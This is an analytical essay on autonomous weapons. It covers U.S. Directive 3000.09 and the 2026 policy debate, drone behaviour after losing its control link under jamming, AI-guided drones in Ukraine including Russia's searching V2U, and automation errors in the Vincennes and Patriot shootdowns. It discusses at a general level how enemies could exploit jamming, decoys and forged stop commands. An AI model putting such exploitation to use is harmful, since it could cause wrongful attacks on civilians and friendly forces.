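The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and loss of communications as well as broken parts, so a weapon fooled by an enemy counts as a failure even if every component worked. Its term "unintended engagement" also covers attacks that do more harm to bystanders than the commander would accept or the law of war allows.

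The directive also addresses the always side. It asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It sets no numerical limit. Carl Walske's 1968 letter gave nuclear designers separate figures for accidents and for normal conditions. Directive 3000.09 instead makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how the department sets minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The lack of a single limit is understandable, since an error rate that is acceptable over the open sea would be far too high in a city. But without a figure for at least some settings, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the department gives to each side.

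### The argument over definitions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. It is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest available.

CSIS argues that the update should make the definition cover software as well as drones and missiles. Command programs can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike, and CSIS expects them to do this soon without an operator. The 2023 text partly supports this concern because it excludes autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", which might include a targeting program on a distant server. The gap matters because a program that directs hundreds of drones can do as much damage as all of them together.

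The proposal is less clear about programs that advise people. CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. But its proposed definition covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would exclude a program that recommends targets if a person approved each one, even if that person took only a few seconds.

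*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours tightening the existing definitions and argues that people routinely confuse the categories. A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 directive, which sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but "in the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack.

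Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the policy was designed to adapt to new technology. That flexibility depends partly on general terms such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision had kept this phrase from 2012 and missed a chance to clarify it. A Senate defence bill in 2026 also used the phrase without explaining what the judgement would involve. A vague standard can cover both a missile aimed at one ship and a drone that searches for hours, but engineers can't easily test whether a weapon meets it.

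Senator Gallego (2026) was more concerned about haste. In a letter to the defense secretary, he asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. An accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, so an enemy could gain from a wrongful attack without destroying anything itself. The enemy therefore has a reason to make the system violate the "never" requirement by striking the wrong target, as well as to jam or evade it.

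### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The strongest reason to let weapons select targets is that people often do it badly. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some commit atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. A machine does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence.

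*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the kind of mistake that worries Arkin's side. In August 2009 Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Several sources had agreed, but people who already expect an enemy may not be judging independently of one another.

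Ramos nevertheless opposes removing people from the decision. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, and that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude. But in close ground combat, a soldier has to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks AI structurally cannot replace human judgement there. The example is a good reason to expect more errors in a street than at sea, but it doesn't show that AI could never make that judgement.

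Scharre grants that autonomous systems may outperform people in normal conditions, but thinks they can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He was referring to the general-purpose models of the time, but a narrow program that recognises one type of radar might be much more dependable.

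A fair test would give people and machines the same scenes and the same time to decide, and would include disguises and unfamiliar situations. It must count missed targets as well as wrongful attacks, because a machine could hit fewer civilians only by firing less often and missing more targets. Neither Ramos nor Scharre offers such a comparison.

The test should also compare machines with the right people. A drone operator far from the fighting is in no more danger than the drone's computer and can wait just as safely. The argument from fear therefore supports taking people out of the line of fire much more than it supports taking them out of the decision. Machines may still be faster, and they do not get tired.

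Even if autonomous weapons had a lower average error rate than soldiers, a shared flaw could make them all fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack on a given day, independently of one another. About ten will do so each day, and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 identical weapons instead share a flaw that appears on one day in 200 and makes every one of them attack wrongly, the average falls to five wrongful attacks a day, but there are 1,000 on the days when the flaw appears and none on the others. An army that looked only at the average would choose the weapons, and might see no sign of the flaw for months.

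Scharre prefers to combine software and human judgment wherever possible, with software finding and checking targets and a person approving the attack. If their mistakes are largely independent, requiring both to agree would prevent many wrongful attacks but also block some valid ones. It also requires a working communications link between them and enough time for the person to respond.

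## Jamming and the rule for a weapon that has lost its operator

An enemy can use a radio transmitter to break the link between a weapon and its operator. Most small attack drones send video to an operator, who sends steering commands back. A jammer floods their frequencies with noise until the operator loses the picture or the drone stops receiving commands. If every attack needs the operator's consent, jamming can block that too. Requiring consent helps ensure that a drone never attacks when it should not, but it also means the drone will not always attack when it should, because an enemy can stop it without shooting it down.

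Codes keep an enemy from forging consent, but they cannot help when no message arrives. The Congressional Research Service notes a common belief that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems might fail.

A drone can also lose its link when no enemy is involved. Hills and the curve of the Earth interfere with radio signals over longer distances, as The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) explains. A lost link alone is therefore poor evidence that an enemy is near.

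### What a drone can do when the link fails

Designers have to settle in advance what a drone does after losing its link. They have five main options.

| Default | What the attacker gives up | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack, though the drone may fly again | Jam the approaches to a target, or follow the drone to its launch team |
| Wait for the link | Flying time, and perhaps the drone | Keep jamming until the battery runs out |
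| Disarm and land | The attack and usually the drone | Collect the drone and study it |
| Continue to a target the operator chose | The chance to call off the attack | Jam the link before the operator has chosen, or swap the target for a decoy |
| Search for a new target | The operator's choice of target | Set out decoys, or provoke an attack on the wrong thing |

Returning, waiting and disarming all prevent an attack without consent, so a working jammer protects whatever is within its range. Returning wastes the least, provided the drone can find its way home alone. A drone that lands should disarm first, because a live warhead in a field endangers whoever finds it. The enemy may still learn from the wreck. Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee, a drone that a venture led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt supplies to Ukraine, and reported on the quality of its electronics.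 Ukrainian developers encrypt their software partly because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

A drone that continues to a chosen target after its link fails is still carrying out a person's decision, but that person can no longer change it. If a bus pulls up beside the target, nobody can stop the attack. The risk grows with the distance the drone flies alone. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, it covers 400 metres in 16 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80 seconds.

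Another drawback of searching is that the enemy decides when it begins. An operator may be considering each attack carefully, but as soon as someone switches on a jammer, the drone starts choosing targets by description. An enemy who wanted a damaging accident could wait until the drone was near a village or a friendly patrol before jamming it. Gallego's warning about deliberately triggered incidents applies especially to weapons with this default.

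Designers can also combine the options. A drone might wait for a minute and then return home, or search only within a strip of the front that civilians have left.

### One hundred drones under jamming

An example with invented figures shows how jamming changes the choice. A force sends out 100 drones, each able to make one attack. Jamming cuts off 60 of them from their operators, 30 after the operator has chosen a target.

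Drones that keep their links hit a valid target 80 per cent of the time and make a wrongful engagement 1 per cent of the time. The figures are 60 and 2 per cent for drones that continue alone to a chosen target, and 50 and 8 per cent for drones that search.

If every drone without a link aborts, only the 40 linked drones attack, and they score 32 hits with 0.4 wrongful engagements on average. Letting 30 drones continue to their chosen targets adds 18 hits and 0.6 wrongful engagements. Letting the other 30 search for targets adds 15 hits and 2.4 wrongful engagements. The table also shows the results if 90 drones lose their links, again half of them after the choice of target.

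| Rule after losing the link | Hits, 60 jammed | Wrongful, 60 jammed | Hits, 90 jammed | Wrongful, 90 jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 32 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Continue to a chosen target | 50 | 1.0 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Continue, or search if no target was chosen | 65 | 3.4 | 57.5 | 4.6 |

The rule that allows searching produces twice as many hits as aborting when 60 drones are jammed, and seven times as many when 90 are jammed. By jamming more drones, the enemy increases the advantage of the rule with the least human control.

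However, the number of wrongful engagements per extra hit does not depend on how many drones the enemy jams. Continuing causes one for every 30 extra hits, and searching causes one for about every six. A commander who thinks six hits are not worth one wrongful engagement therefore has no reason to change that view when jamming gets worse, unless the force needs a minimum number of hits. If it takes 50 hits to stop an assault, continuing is enough with 60 drones jammed, but only searching is enough with 90 jammed. Under the decision rule described earlier, jamming justifies a looser rule only when it raises the loss from holding back.

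The timing of the jamming also matters. If all 60 drones lost their links before the operator had chosen a target, continuing would produce the same 32 hits as aborting. Searching would still produce 62, with 5.2 wrongful engagements. An attacker can keep drones from losing their links before a target is chosen, without letting them search, by having operators choose targets from further away, but the drones then fly further with nobody able to stop them.

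The example assumes fixed error rates, but an enemy who knew that the drones searched for targets would set out decoys and disguise the real ones. If that halved the hits from searching and doubled the wrongful engagements, searching would yield fewer than two extra hits per wrongful engagement.

### Finishing an attack alone in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use jammers heavily. The New York Times reports that jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions and also appeared on tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence systems. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served from late 2024 to early 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes his description of these drones as "highly susceptible" to jamming.

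The share of attacks that fail because of jamming is hard to estimate. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. CSIS gives a success rate of only 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation, but it blames unskilled operators as well as electronic warfare. The nets soldiers hang and the cages they fit to vehicles also stop drones whose links are working.

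Developers on both sides responded mainly with software that finishes an attack on a target the operator has chosen. In 2025, a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa attacked a suspected Russian drone team in warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones, so Lipa used a Bumblebee drone. The navigator checked the camera image against a digital map and agreed on the building, and Lipa flipped a switch to hand control to the software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers.

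The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module called Underdog that adds a similar ability to other manufacturers' drones. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it. Early versions had a range of 400 metres, which had grown to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. Another Ukrainian module, TFL-1, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, even if terrain or jamming has cut the link, according to RBC-Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, in May 2025 Russia began mass-producing the Tyuvik, which also strikes targets that operators have chosen.

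The New York Times described a test in which an unarmed drone with an Underdog module chased a car for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. The pilot twice let the drone dive almost to the car and then took back control, which jamming might have made impossible on a battlefield. The test was also easier than combat because it took place in daylight, with no power lines in the way and no other traffic. At one point the drone turned around, and the software briefly offered the pilot's own van as a target. The module can follow whatever the pilot marks, so the pilot is the main protection against marking the wrong thing.

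These systems have spread quickly, though from a low base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry built nearly two million drones of all kinds. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules. But by then Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare*, and drones under full human control still caused most battlefield wounds. By July 2026, Axe was describing AI guidance as widespread. It had also reached fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which that spring began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

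Axe writes that the technology "largely solved" the jamming problem, which seems right for the last stretch of the flight. But if a drone depends on a pilot until it is 2,000 metres from its target, a jammer with a longer range can still stop it, unless the drone can also navigate by itself.

### Hit rates and who measured them

Most of the published hit rates come from people who make, sell or use the weapons. DroneXL's *Eric Schmidt AI Drones Hit 70% Kill Rate Ukraine* (2026) takes its figure for the Bumblebee from a sales pamphlet. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives results for TFL-1 from early trials and from a brigade that used it in combat.

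| Weapon | Reported success rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Manually flown drones, 2024 | 30 to 50 per cent | An unnamed Ukrainian official |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10 to 20 per cent | CSIS, drawing on interviews |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70 to 80 per cent | CSIS, drawing on interviews |
| Bumblebee | Over 70 per cent | The sales pamphlet |
| TFL-1, early trials | 10 hits in 10 launches | Test data |
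| TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | About 50 per cent | Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade |

The brigade's figure is the most informative, because it comes from a user in combat and is less flattering than the trials. But it covers only 20 attacks, and ten hits in 20 are compatible with a true hit rate of about 30 to 70 per cent, which overlaps with the official's range for manually flown drones. The brigade may also have saved the modules for targets that jammers protected. The perfect score in the trials is weaker evidence than it looks, since a weapon that hits 80 per cent of the time would score ten out of ten in about one trial in nine.

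Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* that, according to the head of the company behind it, TFL-1 made drone strikes two to four times as effective. If "effective" refers to the hit rate, a fourfold increase is possible only for units that were hitting less than 25 per cent of the time. The claim therefore fits CSIS's low starting figure better than the official's higher one.

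CSIS's comparison suggests a large improvement, with one or two drones now often doing a job that used to take eight or nine. But CSIS's interviewees included manufacturers, and Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. Technicians who work with AI drones told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones under skilled human control. Both accounts could be true, because few pilots are highly skilled and even a skilled pilot can do little without a signal. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

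These figures all measure the always side of the dilemma. They can replace the example's invented hit rates, but none measures how often drones attack the wrong target, so the example's rates of wrongful engagement remain invented.

### A drone that searches by itself

Russia's V2U drone is the clearest reported case of a weapon that searches. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its computer contains an AI module from the American company Nvidia. Russia has reportedly used the drones in groups of two to about six.

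In a study for CSIS, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no sign of the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also seem to coordinate through visual markings, which would let them work together without radio. Such a weapon would search as its normal mode of operation, not as an emergency default, and would have no control link to jam.

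The missing parts are good evidence that nobody steers the V2U in flight. They do not show how it chooses targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to a target loaded before launch. The evidence that it selects targets itself is its computing power and observed behaviour, and nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian sources. The New York Times wrote in December 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because a drone can choose its own target even if people plan and launch the mission.

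OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an incident record based on press reports, links these drones to market attacks that injured people. The published accounts do not establish whether the software misidentified the market. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* raises the possibility that Russia is training the software to attack civilian vehicles. If commanders wanted to hit civilians, the attacks were unlawful but the weapon did what they intended, so better target recognition would not have prevented them. If they did not, the market attacks are a known case of wrongful engagement by a searching weapon. Bondar reports that Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite the civilian casualties, which suggests that its commanders either accept such errors or do not consider the attacks mistaken.

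### Control through a cable

A drone can avoid jamming and stay under its operator's control if the signals travel through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds as it flies. Radio noise does not affect the cable, so the operator can see the target, approve the attack and call it off until the last moment. This comes closer to meeting both demands than any of the lost-link defaults does.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian "sleeper" drones, also controlled by cable, that lie beside Ukrainian supply roads until a potential target approaches. They work like landmines, but the cable lets a person decide which vehicle to attack.

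The cable has a fixed length, adds weight and can snag or break. Each operator can control only one drone at a time, as Calibre Defence points out, so a force short of soldiers cannot easily use cabled drones for a mass attack. Army Technology says that fibre-optic drones reportedly fail to hit their targets as much as 80 per cent of the time, but it does not explain how anyone measured this. Some of those drones may have found nothing suitable to attack, which would be a failure of the always side only if a valid target was there.

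Cable drones could be worthwhile under heavy jamming even with a success rate of 20 per cent. In the example, 100 of them would score 20 hits. With 90 of 100 radio drones jammed, the radio drones would score eight hits if they abort when jammed and 35 if they continue to a chosen target. Cable drones do better than radio drones that abort once jammers stop more than 75 in 100. A commander therefore has a reason to choose cables only if being able to call off every attack matters more than scoring the most hits.

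A cable also does not remove the need for a lost-link rule, because the drone must do something if the cable breaks.

### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 had an explicit lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could continue to a chosen target but could not search for a new one.

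The Department of Defense left that clause out of the January 2023 version, which was still the core policy in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No later version appears to be public.

The 2023 text addresses part of the same problem through other rules. A weapon that cannot attack within the commander's limits must stop or ask an operator, and without a link it can only stop. But a drone that searched within those limits would not break this rule. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, and this includes a drone that waits for consent until someone jams it and then searches.

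The deletion had a limited effect, because the 2012 clause applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which did not need the senior review, and officials could already approve a weapon that searches for its own targets through that review. But it removed a requirement that engineers could test directly by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The current exemption from review covers semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, and intent is harder to test. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a war in which jammers were stopping most attacks would be an obvious reason to request a waiver.

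Cable-guided drones may fall outside the directive, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives wire-guided ones as an example. The exclusion makes sense while an operator is steering through the cable, but it would make less sense for a drone whose software took over when the cable broke.

### Stop commands and who can send them

An operator may also want to stop a drone that is already flying alone. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. According to The New York Times, supporters of human control ideally want both a way to abort a single strike and a kill switch for a whole system.

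A stop command protects the never side only if it arrives. If a drone continues its attack until it receives one, a jammer can block the command and the attack will go on. If the drone needs repeated permission to continue, jamming ends the attack, as it does under the abort rule. Designers can compromise by letting each permission last for a fixed time. A drone with a two-minute permission could cross a jammed area that takes 90 seconds to fly through, but if it malfunctioned, operators might be unable to stop it for up to two minutes.

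A short coded command to stop can get through noise that would ruin live video. But without the video, the operator may not know that anything is wrong, so the command is most useful when the operator learns of a reason to stop in another way, such as from news of a ceasefire or of friendly troops entering the area.

The command also creates a vulnerability, since anyone who could forge it could stop every drone that obeyed it. The same objection applies to destruct devices on nuclear missiles, but a small risk of forgery is easier to accept on drones, because losing 100 drones might mean losing a battle, while losing its retaliatory missiles could leave a country defenceless.

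The 2012 directive required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the department for removing references to control, which an official said it had done for technical accuracy. The new version still requires protection against unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This wording may cover a forged stop command better, since an enemy who only shuts a weapon down has interfered with it without taking control of it.

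In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The same passage requires such systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The military is thus supposed to be able to stop its weapons while nobody else can. Good codes can come close to achieving this, but an enemy might exploit any receiver that can accept a stop command. The surest way to prevent an enemy from stopping a drone by radio is to leave out the receiver, as the V2U's designers seem to have done, but then its own side cannot stop it by radio either.

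## Defences that must fire faster than a person can judge

An operator can have a working link to a weapon and still have too little time to decide whether to fire. This happens most often to crews defending a ship or a base. A missile detected by radar 25 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 83 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all that time deciding. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the crew wants to hit it 10 kilometres out to leave time for another shot after a miss. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second takes 11 seconds to travel that far.

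| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | The system tracks and classifies the missile |
| 10 to 39 | People can decide |
| 39 | Last moment to launch the interceptor |
| 50 | The interceptor meets the missile 10 km out |
| 83 | The missile arrives if nothing has stopped it |

That leaves the crew 29 seconds to decide. Against a missile three times as fast they would have none, because the interceptor would have to launch within six seconds, before the system had finished classifying the target. The crew could get about 13 seconds by planning to hit it only two kilometres out, but a miss would then leave no time for a second shot, so the extra time for judgement helps the never side at the expense of the always side.

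Attackers can also fire many missiles at once, in a saturation attack. With eight tracks on the screen, one officer has less than four seconds for each. If a careful check takes 10 seconds, the officer can finish only two. A system that fires only with the officer's consent will let the other six through, while one that fires unless the officer objects will engage them unchecked. If one of the eight is a friendly aircraft and the officer picks tracks at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that nobody checks it.

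*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Several short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, and the Russian S-400 needs nine or ten. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate that quickly. But these figures measure how fast a system can fire, and a faster system gives people more time to decide if the target is still far away. Late detection and large numbers of targets do more to keep people from making the decision.

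### From the Stark to the Vincennes

According to Bode and Watts, the crew of the frigate USS Stark observed an Iraqi fighter over the Persian Gulf for an hour in May 1987, and the captain decided not to engage it. The fighter then fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. The captain had plenty of time to decide, but the United States was not at war with Iraq.

After this failure on the always side, the Navy gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire and stressed that they did not have to wait until somebody shot at them.

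On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and missiles. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded.

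| | Crew's reports | Aegis recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters had used | 6760, on a channel that civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,950 feet at missile launch, and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Path | Moving into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor |

The mistaken identification began when an operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. For almost 90 seconds, he left the device that reads transponder codes pointed at the airfield instead of tracking the aircraft with it. The device probably picked up a military plane on the ground, whose signal could reach the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. He announced that the airliner was an F-14.

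Another operator, convinced that an attack was coming, called out falling altitudes while his own console showed the aircraft climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to Captain Rogers without checking his own console. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude in real time. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one gun out of action and the ship heeling over in a hard turn.

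Seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers knew of the possible threat for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds, which is still far longer than the 29 seconds in the example. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The crew was limited more by attention than by time, since a glance at the right console would have taken only a few seconds.

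The crew also gave too much weight to the aircraft's failure to answer repeated warnings. Its pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't listening on the emergency frequency, so silence was almost as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. The ship had received detailed warnings about F-14s but little current information about airline traffic, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's control centre in one week that month.

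Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe had at first announced that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

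It is still uncertain why the operator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new data to fit what they expect. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so their diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude. Bode and Watts report another explanation, that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending. If so, the data were correct but the track numbers helped mislead the crew.

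Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This is a good argument for better displays, and Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It is a weaker argument for letting the machine decide, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types. Even without the F-14 report, the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile", and a program that automatically fired at every such contact within 10 miles would have killed the 290 people on board.

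The frigate USS Sides was nearby, and its captain judged the airliner harmless. His decision was easier because the plane wasn't flying towards his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, and it disciplined nobody.

### Patriot in 2003

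The Army's Patriot system had the opposite problem, because its crews believed it when it was wrong. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire at a target in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist, draws in *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in a nuclear war, when its users would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft.

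When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not react fast enough to ballistic missiles. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the overall rate below 9 per cent. The Army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but says nobody acted on it.

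During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles covered the many types found worldwide, instead of the threat known to be in Iraq. It also listed the state of the Tornado's transponder, the Patriot crew's training and the battery's isolation from other units among the possible causes.

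Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before Patriot fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found an American F-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

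The standby rule failed because the order to prepare also removed the last barrier to firing. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that recommendation unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Two of the Patriot units' 11 engagements in that campaign, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Similar mistakes had occurred in earlier tests, so this kind of error was no surprise.

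After the F-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units often had too little time to ask, and Hawley says the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The rule corrected a failure on the never side by giving up much of the always side, the reverse of the change that followed the attack on the Stark.

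### Why a veto can be worth so little

Patriot crews had to watch a machine that was usually right and intervene when it was wrong. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley cites considerable evidence that people in this position are slower to notice abnormal events and to regain control. They also lose skills they no longer practise. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

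Hawley's evidence for over-reliance comes mainly from accidents, tests and long experience, and he gives no error rates. His evidence is consistent with the Wharton study described earlier, in which users of language models checked the results less and less. Neither source shows how many wrongful engagements a better-trained crew would prevent.

Crews who are told to be more suspicious also need time and information to check the system's labels. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as missiles, and two of them are friendly aircraft. A crew that accepts every label will fire at both aircraft. A suspicious crew with no new information might reject half the labels at random. On average it would fire at one aircraft and let 49 missiles through. A crew with time to compare flight paths and transponder signals might reject nine in ten of the wrong labels and only one in 50 of the right ones. It would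 fire at a friendly aircraft in about one in five such attacks and let about two missiles through in each.

Hawley wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when they can and cannot trust the system. After 2003 the Army added some such incidents to its training and taught crews how to query a classification. It did not lengthen the training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

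He wants to keep the automatic mode, because operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack and let missiles through.

### Release rules for drones and missiles

In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the task force that coordinates these defences. The memo responds to a rise in unauthorised drone flights over American bases and is meant mainly to speed up the buying and fielding of such equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

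Vincent mentions no matching record of approvals that lead to a wrongful engagement. If none exists, an official who refuses a request creates a report, but one who approves it too readily does not. This favours the always side even if the rules for firing stay the same. In a separate agreement that month, federal agencies promised to counter drones without compromising civilian safety, which may give the never side some protection. Vincent does not say whether a person has to approve each shot.

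Golden Dome is a planned American missile defence that may include interceptors in orbit. On 14 September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) supports the programme but argues that a person would not have time to decide on each shot in a large attack.

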